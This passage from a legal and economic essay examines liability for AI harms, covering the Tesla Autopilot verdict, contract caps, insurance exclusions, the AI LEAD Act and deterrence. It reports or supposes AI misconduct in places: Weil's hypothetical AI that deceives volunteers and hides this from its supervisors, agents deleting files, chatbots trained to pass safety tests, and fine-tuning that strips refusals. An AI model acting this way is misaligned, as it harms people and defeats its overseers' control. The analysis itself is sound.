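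Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame. Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) argues that no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. One of the plaintiffs' experts had also conceded that McGee could have been looking for his phone even if the car had not had Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom had let the design claim go to trial anyway, because an injury can have more than one legal cause and there was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent.

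In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides's parents at $59 million.

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
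| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | about $42.6 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. If Florida had kept joint and several liability, Tesla might have owed the whole $129 million in compensation, less whatever McGee had paid.

The driver's share of fault may also lower the cap on punitive damages against the manufacturer. Tesla argues that Florida caps these damages at three times the compensation a defendant owes after the reduction for other people's fault, which would be about $128 million. If the cap were three times the full loss, it would be $387 million, and the jury's $200 million punitive award would be well below it.

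Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. The appeals court could still reduce the award or throw it out.

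### Watching a system that is usually right

Experts call McGee's problem automation complacency. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) explains that people get bored when they have nothing to do but supervise, and that they trust automated driving too much. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that regular users of partial automation often treat their cars as fully self-driving despite the warnings (Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025)).

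If that is how people normally behave, a manufacturer should expect it. The verdict suggests a company can't pass all the responsibility to a human supervisor when its own records show the supervisor isn't watching. An operator that assigns one employee to approve 2,000 chatbot answers a day would be in a similar position if its logs showed her approving each in a second.

The objection is that safety features have drawbacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane may also brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. Tesla adds that any driver aid may embolden a few reckless people while protecting many others, and that large verdicts will make manufacturers drop such aids. The Chamber's point is a good answer to the complaint about braking but a poor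 one to the complaint about strikeouts, because locking a driver out for a week would only deprive him of a feature he kept misusing, not make the car stop suddenly.

A person's share of the blame depends on what they did. McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20%, which left at least part of Autopilot running. In a later crash, a Tesla ran off a residential street and killed a woman inside her house. A Tesla vice president wrote that the driver had pressed the accelerator "all the way to 100%". If so, he had overridden the system rather than failed to watch it.

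*Benavides* is an imperfect guide to liability for generated text. The case involved a car, which is undisputedly a product, whereas generated text may not be. A driver also has a legal duty to watch the road, and McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Someone reading a chatbot's answer sees only the answer, and an invented lawsuit looks much like a real one. That seems a reason to blame readers less, although they usually have more time to check than a driver does.

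The victims in *Benavides* were also bystanders who had done nothing wrong. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury assigned Tesla no blame (Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice is both the supervisor and the victim, so any share of the blame a jury gives them reduces their own compensation.

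### What the user agreed to

Developers try to settle in advance, by contract, how a loss is shared. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. The terms limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. They also sent most American users' disputes to arbitration, a private process without a jury, unless the user opted out within 30 days.

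A similar cap in a business contract could change the result in the furniture company's case. Suppose the company pays $200 a month for the agent, and the studio collects the full $22,500 from the company. The company would normally claim $7,500 in contribution from the developer. If the cap covers contribution claims, the company would get only $2,400, a year's fees.

Developers offer business customers indemnities, but mainly for intellectual property claims. OpenAI introduced one, called Copyright Shield, in November 2023. It covered claims that output infringed someone's rights, but not if the customer should have known about the infringement, had switched off safety features or had altered the output. It also excluded trademark claims over a customer's use of output in trade. A shop selling AI-designed shirts could therefore seek indemnity from OpenAI if an artist sued over a copied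 painting, but not if Ohio State University sued over its logo. An indemnity like this would not cover an airline whose chatbot misstates a refund rule. Business terms also commonly require the customer to indemnify the developer for claims over the customer's own application.

None of this binds an injured stranger, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. McGee had to accept a message on his touchscreen before he could use Tesla's steering feature, but Benavides and Angulo had accepted nothing. American courts took this view in car cases long before cars contained software. In 1960 New Jersey's highest court let Helen Henningsen sue Chrysler after the steering failed in a car her husband had bought, although the sales contract he signed disclaimed almost all liability.

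A contract can still indirectly affect someone who isn't a party to it. The furniture company's promise to check what the agent does is evidence that it was careless not to check. If the jury therefore raises the company's share of fault from 60% to 80% and lowers the developer's from 30% to 10%, the developer owes the studio $2,500 under several liability instead of $7,500. The studio then depends even more on the furniture company being able to pay.

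### Models that somebody else changes

A developer whose model runs inside another company's product can argue that it only supplied a component. Under the component-maker rule that Judge Conway applied to Google in *Garcia*, a company that sells a motor with no defects, for example, isn't responsible just because somebody puts it in a dangerous toy.

It is harder to say whether a general-purpose language model is sound. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had told testers where to find knives and how to light matches. Those answers might be acceptable from an assistant for adults. OpenAI could argue that the toy maker chose the wrong component or gave it the wrong instructions. A parent could reply that a model that has been told it is playing a teddy bear should not give such answers to anyone. OpenAI cut off the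 toy maker's access, which showed that it could stop a customer from using its model.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up that power by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then download the model, run it and train it further, which can easily weaken its safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the refusals from GPT-3.5, which was not open-weight, by training it further on ten examples at a cost of less than 20 cents.

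Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about altered machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a young worker's hand was crushed. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though it had reason to know what the employer was doing. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its guard, the same court added that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about a modification it can foresee.

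By analogy, a developer in New York might not be liable for harm done after somebody deliberately trained the safeguards out of its model, but might have to warn that this is easy to do. The analogy is imperfect because cutting up a safety gate defeats the machine's design, whereas developers publish weights partly so that people will modify them. If an ordinary, harmless modification also weakens the safeguards, that looks more like a fault in the original model.

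### The AI LEAD Act and California's chatbot law

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would divide responsibility by statute and put most of it on the developer. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system.

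The operator, which the bill calls the deployer, would be liable like a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise a court would have to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was a party to the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the operator would be liable in its place and could then seek indemnity from the developer. The EU's product rules similarly provide a series of substitute defendants. Such a rule would help a plaintiff like Morgan McMillan, whose seller in China never answered her lawsuit, if the claim were about an AI system.

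The bill would also stop developers from using contract terms that waive rights, dictate the forum or "unreasonably" limit liability. The furniture company's $2,400 cap might be unenforceable under that rule, though the bill doesn't define an unreasonable limit.

The bill's division of liability is generous to careless operators. Using an agent as its developer intended counts as neither modification nor misuse, so the furniture company's owner would drop out of the federal case even though the jury thought her 60% responsible. The studio could still sue her company under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict. The bill's approach is nearly the reverse of Schneier and Sanders's proposal, which holds whoever deploys an agent responsible for it.

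The bill's drafting also needs work. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it reaches much further than ordinary product liability. A "claimant" can be a company, but the section on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and government attorneys. A freelance designer could therefore sue over her lost drawings, while the studio, as a company, apparently could not. Where both the developer and the operator are at fault, each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. Joint and several liability would make each liable for the whole loss, but "portion" limits each to its own share, so a court would have to choose between the two rules.

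Open-weight developers would have particular reason to worry about the bill. A change counts as a substantial modification only if it alters the system's purpose, function or design and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Anyone who publishes weights anticipates a great deal of retraining, so the developer might stay liable for most of the resulting harm. Unlike the EU directive, the bill has no exemption for software that people give away. A developer could state a narrow intended use, but a court might not take that seriously for a model anyone can download.

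PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee. States have meanwhile passed narrower laws. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots and puts its duties on the operator, defined as whoever makes the chatbot available to users. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and, every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An injured user can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A separate company that trained the model has no duties under SB 243, but if it were sued, AB 316 would stop it from blaming the AI's autonomy.

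### Insurance that leaves AI out

An operator that has to pay will claim on its insurance. Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Older policies rarely mentioned AI, so they may have covered harm from it even though insurers hadn't priced the risk. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are now adding express cover for AI or, more commonly, excluding it.

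Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording that much of the industry uses. Since January 2026 it has offered insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

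The second form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for any personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". Fowler's T-shirt script would fall outside the definition because it combined words from a list and wasn't trained on data. A shop that generated the same slogans with a language model would lose its cover for defamation.

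The form makes no exception for output that a person has checked. If an estate agent's employee uses a chatbot to draft a newsletter, reads it carefully but misses a false accusation against a rival, the insurer can argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. Her employer could answer that the injury arose out of her decision to publish. No court has yet interpreted these exclusions in a leading case.

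It is also unclear how many insurers use Verisk's generative AI exclusions. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' association Big “I”, reported that Verisk expected insurers to adopt them quickly. But in July 2026 Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use them. She thought some would hesitate, since a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to businesses that use it everywhere.

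Lam defends exclusions on the ground that an insurer unable to exclude a risk may refuse to insure the business at all. That is fair, but it doesn't help someone injured by an uninsured business. A small operator without cover may be unable to pay a judgment, and where liability is several, the victim can't recover the operator's share from the developer.

In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the managers of benefit plans. It applies to the use or development of AI, and also to a policyholder's failure to notice that content from someone else was AI-generated. An accountant who relied on figures that a supplier's AI had invented might therefore have no cover, even if she had never used AI herself.

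The furniture company would probably have had trouble getting an insurer to pay even before the new exclusions. Standard general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property, so they generally don't pay for deleted drawings. The company would have needed a cyber policy or cover for professional mistakes, and would have had to check those for exclusions too.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% could trigger a payment, but one that stayed at 95% presumably would not, even if one of its wrong answers ruined somebody. Someone must also measure the chatbot's accuracy before the cover begins.

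## Do these rules make companies test and supervise AI before release?

For a company without a policy like Armilla's, the main legal reason to test is the fear of paying damages. Economists who study accidents mostly judge liability rules by how well that fear gets people to take precautions.

Economic analyses of accident law usually start from Judge Learned Hand's formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi considered who should have to take the precaution. He argued for putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. If an airline's chatbot misstates a refund rule, that is the airline, which knows its own rules. If a brief cites an invented case, it is probably the lawyer. The cheapest cost avoider is harder to identify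 when a general chatbot gives bad medical advice, because the user can't recognise the mistake and the developer can't predict the question.

The economist Steven Shavell distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the example of a driver, whose care is caution per mile and whose activity is the number of miles driven. Under a negligence rule, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no legal reason to do less of the activity that causes them. Strict liability gives it a reason by making it pay for those accidents too.

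### Half a million designs

Suppose a company's software generates 500,000 T-shirt designs and lists them all for sale. Fifty are harmful, perhaps because they accuse real people of crimes, and each does $20,000 of harm. A filter costs $20,000 and stops 80% of the harmful designs. Human review costs $500,000 and stops 90% of the harmful designs that reach the reviewers. (All these figures are invented.)

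| Precaution | Cost | Harmful designs left | Harm left | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Filter | $20,000 | 10 | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Human review | $500,000 | 5 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Both | $520,000 | 1 | $20,000 | $540,000 |

The filter is worth buying because it prevents $800,000 of harm for $20,000. Adding full review would then cost $500,000 and prevent only another $180,000, so the company should skip it. A court could easily get this wrong by comparing review with doing nothing, as a plaintiff's lawyer would be tempted to do. On that comparison, review passes Hand's test because it prevents $900,000 of harm for $500,000. The court should instead consider how much more harm review would prevent once the filter is in place.

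Cheaper kinds of review might still make sense. At $30 an hour, $500,000 pays for about two minutes on each design. Looking at each one for five seconds would cost about $21,000, and would be worth the money if it caught two of the ten harmful designs the filter missed.

Shavell's distinction matters here too. If the company earns 30 cents on each of its half a million designs, it makes $150,000, or $130,000 after paying for the filter. The ten remaining designs do $200,000 of harm. Under negligence, the company owes nothing for that harm because it took every precaution worth taking, so it will keep listing as many designs. Under strict liability, it would lose $70,000, so it would have to list fewer designs or find a better filter. Customers' gains from the shirts should count too, but most designs from a script like Michael Fowler's probably never sell.

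### Why the company might skip the filter

So far the example assumes that the company pays for all the harm it causes. Suppose only 2% of the harm leads to payment. The company then expects to pay $20,000 without the filter and $4,000 with it. The $20,000 filter would save it only $16,000, so it skips a precaution that would have prevented $800,000 of harm. The filter is worth buying to the company only if more than 2.5% of the harm leads to payment.

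Such a low figure is plausible. Harvard researchers who compared New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims concluded that probably fewer than 2% of cases of medical negligence led to a claim. Someone who loses a job because of a chatbot's false accusation may never find out why.

A company can also have too little money for liability to give it a reason to buy the filter. Suppose every victim sues and wins, but the company has only $20,000. It will lose all of it if it does nothing, and if it spends the money on the filter, the ten remaining designs will still bankrupt it. The filter would save the company money only if it had more than $220,000. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's account of this problem to start-ups that sell AI legal services, which often have little money and also limit their liability by contract.

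Character Technologies, the company that Megan Garcia sued, is a real but less clear-cut example. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, nine months after it agreed in principle to settle her case and others (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company, which had more than $50 million in debt, blamed high development costs, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause.

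Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's technology. According to Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, Wired reported that Disney had asked the company to go bankrupt so that Disney could get the technology without the lawsuits. On 3 December, Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, reported that the rest was going to a mysterious buyer called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Families with unpaid claims may have to share whatever the sales raise with other creditors.

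### Reasons not to look

Liability can also discourage a company from checking its output. Suppose a developer searches its chat logs for statements accusing named people of crimes and finds 400 that look false. Before the search, it could truthfully say that nobody there knew about them. Now it has to deal with all 400, or risk doing worse in court than a rival that never searched. This can happen under any rule that depends on knowledge, such as actual malice, notice-based liability, or the requirement that a marketplace know about specific infringements. Prodigy faced a related problem in *Stratton Oakmont* because it screened its message boards.

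Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but that probably doesn't work against a developer that never builds a tool to search for its model's mistakes. Knowing that a model makes mistakes isn't the same as suspecting a particular one. Strict liability is a better answer because ignorance doesn't protect the company. Negligence law also helps if the court asks what the company should have known.

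Testing also creates evidence that plaintiffs can use. If an engineer reports in March that a model goes along with delusions in 3% of long conversations, and the company releases it in April, the plaintiff's lawyer will show the jury that report. A company that never ran the test has no report to hand over. It is unclear how often this stops companies from testing, since developers need tests to build a working model. The threat of a lawsuit may have more effect on what employees write down and on how many reports go through the legal department in the hope of keeping them confidential.

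But having no records can hurt a company too. The presumptions in the EU's new product rules are harder to rebut without test results. In *Walters*, expert testimony about OpenAI's work on hallucinations helped it win, and a developer that had done no such work couldn't have offered that evidence.

Congress dealt with a similar problem in hospitals in 2005 by making the safety reports they send to registered patient-safety organisations confidential. A rule like this for AI might encourage franker testing, but it would also deprive victims of some of the best evidence that a company knew about a danger.

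Disclaimers are another problem, because adding one costs almost nothing while reducing errors is expensive. The think tank AEI argues that *Walters* encourages companies to add warnings and reduce errors, and gives journalists a reason to check AI output themselves. Calabresi might well agree that checking fell to the journalist in that case, who already had the court papers. But the judge treated the warnings to him as enough on their own to defeat the claim. If a developer could rely on that part of the ruling against every claimant, it would have no legal reason to pay for accuracy as well. It would have more reason under the EU's product rules and under American design-defect law, where a warning generally doesn't excuse a company from adopting a reasonable safer design.

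### Aircraft owners who could no longer sue

Researchers have measured what people did when liability changed, though mostly in aviation and medicine. In 1994 Congress barred product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used this cutoff to study the planes' owners and pilots.

Their model explains why owners might change their behaviour. If the manufacturer bears a share $s$ of a loss $L$, the owner bears $(1-s)L$. Each spends on safety only until another dollar would reduce their own expected loss by less than a dollar. If they split the loss equally, both therefore spend too little. The 1994 law in effect reduced $s$ to zero for older planes, so the owners of those planes bore the whole loss and had more reason to be careful.

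The researchers followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. After controlling for age, model and year, they found that the yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11% when owners lost the right to sue. They got almost the same figure from planes that turned 18 after the law had passed. When they pretended that Congress had passed it in 1987, the effect disappeared. A narrower comparison of 17- and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67% from a low base. According to Alexander Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), the fall in accidents was 13.6% in the published version of the study.

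The effect is surprisingly large, given that pilots already have strong reasons to avoid crashing, regardless of the law. But it doesn't show that liability fails to make manufacturers careful. The manufacturers had built these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, which made the study possible. Unlike those manufacturers, an AI developer can change a chatbot overnight.

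The result applies best to people who control how they use AI. The owner of the furniture company whose agent deleted a studio's drawings would have less reason to require approval for deletions if the developer had to pay for all the damage. That is a reason to worry about the AI LEAD Act, under which courts would usually dismiss claims against operators when the developer can pay. The result applies much less to a 14-year-old talking to a chatbot, and not at all to a bookshop that Google's software has falsely accused of fraud.

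Liability can also make the safest products too expensive. According to Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, small-plane manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They argue that this reduced sales of new small planes by 90% and left people flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. They also argue that it increased sales of homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in sales, since the period included an oil shock and a deep recession. Still, two large manufacturers stopped making small planes over liability concerns and resumed soon after the 1994 law. Stricter rules for commercial chatbots might push some users towards the rough equivalent of a homebuilt plane, an open-weight model that they download and alter at home.

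### Jaw implants and DuPont

Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer for the implants. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and patients sued the companies that had supplied the silicone. Frightened suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of other implants too.

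*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials abroad. Patenting by the materials suppliers did not fall noticeably. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

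The researchers estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not calculate how many injuries those devices might have caused. They say the same thing could happen in AI. Like DuPont, a model developer sells a general-purpose input to many small companies, some of which would go bankrupt if they were sued. OpenAI has already cut off the maker of a talking teddy bear. If developers were liable for everything their customers built, they might refuse to deal with any toy maker, or with any start-up working on mental health.

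But implants were a small part of DuPont's business, so it lost little by leaving the market, while OpenAI could hardly stop offering its products to the public. A developer can also change how its model behaves, whereas DuPont could do little about another company's jaw implants. The study therefore gives good reason not to make processor suppliers liable, but weaker reason to exempt the company that trained the model.

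Other research, however, suggests that liability can encourage innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Their own 2017 study found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer devices. Their more recent paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits over medical devices reduced new launches in the affected category but also seemed to lead firms to develop safer devices.

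### Doctors and malpractice

Malpractice law should be good evidence of whether liability makes people more careful, because American doctors have faced negligence claims for generations. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed more than 30 studies for a 2020 paper in the medical journal *JAMA* and concluded that greater liability was not associated with better care.

Liability can make medical care more expensive. In a 1996 study of elderly patients with serious heart disease, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that state laws directly limiting doctors' liability reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. They concluded that doctors had been practising defensive medicine, ordering treatment partly to avoid lawsuits. The equivalent for an AI company would be making its chatbot refuse to discuss any symptom.

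The standard that courts apply may influence companies more than the amount of damages they award. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found in 2016 that medical care improved when states changed their laws to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but did not get worse when states capped damages. If that holds for AI, a clear rule about which tests a careful developer runs might do more to make companies test their systems than larger awards would.

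Liability may work better on developers than on doctors. A large developer may pay its own damages, while most doctors have insurance whose price depends little on their own record. A developer can also prevent the same mistake in millions of conversations with a single change in training, while a doctor's mistake usually harms one patient.

### What changed while families were suing

AI companies have changed their products while facing lawsuits. Character.AI announced new safety features in October 2024, the week Garcia sued, and a separate model for teenagers that December. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and OpenAI released parental controls on 29 September.

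It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed, because a lot else was happening. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into both companies and several others on 11 September 2025. Parents who were suing testified in the Senate a few days later. California's governor signed SB 243, the state's law on companion chatbots, on 13 October. On 28 October senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and Character.AI announced its own restriction the next day.

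Meta also announced parental controls for its chatbot characters that October, after Reuters published internal Meta rules that allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. That suggests bad publicity can be enough to make a company add safeguards, at least when regulators are also interested.

Publicity and regulation are also connected to the lawsuits. The public learned what ChatGPT had written to Adam Raine mainly because his parents put it in a court document. A lawsuit can therefore lead to a safer product even if no court finds the company liable. To separate the effects of lawsuits, publicity and regulation, a researcher could compare companies that families sued with similar companies they did not, or look for internal emails about why managers approved each change.

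The changes may not have worked very well either. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counted more than 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June 2026. Four months later, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites that rating to argue for a legal duty of care, and points out that companies can quietly withdraw voluntary safeguards.

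### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Ordinary damages can't do much to deter companies from taking extreme risks, because a company that causes a catastrophe won't be able to pay for it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to charge companies for that risk when something smaller goes wrong.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would divide that amount among the 100 victims as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

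He would combine this with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. The company would then have to satisfy an insurer before releasing the model.

Weil's proposal would depart sharply from current law. He acknowledges that courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and he adds in his summary of the proposal, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In his example, punitive damages are 200 times compensatory damages. In 2003 the US Supreme Court threw out an award with a ratio of 145 to 1 and wrote that few awards with ratios above single digits would be constitutional. Weil says a legislature could adopt his plan. A statute would give companies fair warning, but it couldn't override the Constitution.

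The jury would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and neither side could offer much evidence for a particular figure. If the jury chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before anything has gone wrong. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but the jury's estimate would still be very uncertain.

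The plan also depends on warning shots, small incidents that reveal a larger danger. If executives don't expect any, they won't expect to pay. They might also learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the larger risk. Weil would therefore base the punitive award heavily on whether the precautions needed to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. A false accusation against a bookshop would probably not qualify. An incident in which an AI agent deleted a stranger's files to save its owner money might, because someone could have connected the same agent to a hospital's records.

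Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that developers who must pay for the harm they cause will give up only products whose risks exceed their benefits. Weil is responding to critics who worry that liability will keep useful products off the market. One of them, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage.

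That is true if the developer also collects the benefits, but often it can't. If a chatbot persuades 1,000 people to see a doctor in time and talks one person out of it, the developer may have to pay damages in that one case but earns nothing extra for helping the others. Weil would use subsidies to fix this, which makes sense in theory, though someone would have to design and fund them.

### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

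Kaminski notes in *The Developing Law of AI* that AI harms tend to occur at scale and are hard to trace to a cause, which makes them better suited to regulation than to lawsuits. A licensing system, in which a regulator must approve a product before release, works even if victims never sue and the company has no money. In the T-shirt example, a regulator could require the filter. But a cautious regulator might also require full human review, making the company spend $500,000 to prevent $180,000 of harm. Weil adds that regulators know less than the laboratories and are better at enforcing established safety practices than at getting anyone to discover new ones.

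Mandatory testing leaves the release decision to the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants chatbot companies to test for dangers to minors and publish the results. Such a rule would largely solve the problem of incriminating records, because no company could gain an advantage by having no test records. Plaintiffs and customers could also compare companies' results. But companies may train their chatbots to pass the required test, especially if it uses short conversations and the danger appears after months of use.

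A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets an agreed standard. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes one for developers certified by private bodies that the government has authorised. Makers of the riskiest medical devices already have similar protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that a federal licence for these devices blocks many claims under state law. A safe harbour gives a company a strong reason to do the required tests and keep records of them, but little reason to do more. For example, if the standard called for a filter that stopped only 20% of harmful designs, most companies would buy that filter rather than a better one.

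Compulsory insurance deals with companies that have too little to lose. If every victim claimed, an insurer would expect to pay $1 million for the T-shirt company without the filter and $200,000 with it, so it could charge $800,000 less if the company used the filter. Even a company with only $20,000 would want that discount. But if only 2% of the harm leads to payment, the discount can't be much more than $16,000, and the company will skip the filter just as it did without insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue more generally in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability.

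Insurance can also make companies careless, since the insurer will pay for the harm. Insurers can respond by charging risky customers more, leaving part of the loss with the company, or refusing to cover anyone who doesn't test. To do this, they need to know what makes AI safer. Cyber insurers ask increasingly detailed questions but have struggled to find out which security measures reduce losses most, according to *Operational Agency* (2026). Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers are most likely to improve safety where the risk is catastrophic, and would make insurance mandatory only for that risk. He expects less benefit for ordinary product accidents, because customers already punish companies for those.

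Courts could multiply damages to make up for the harm that never leads to payment. If 2% of the harm leads to payment, a court would have to multiply each award by 50 to make the T-shirt company face the full $1 million. The company couldn't pay such awards without insurance, and California and several other states don't let insurers cover punitive damages.
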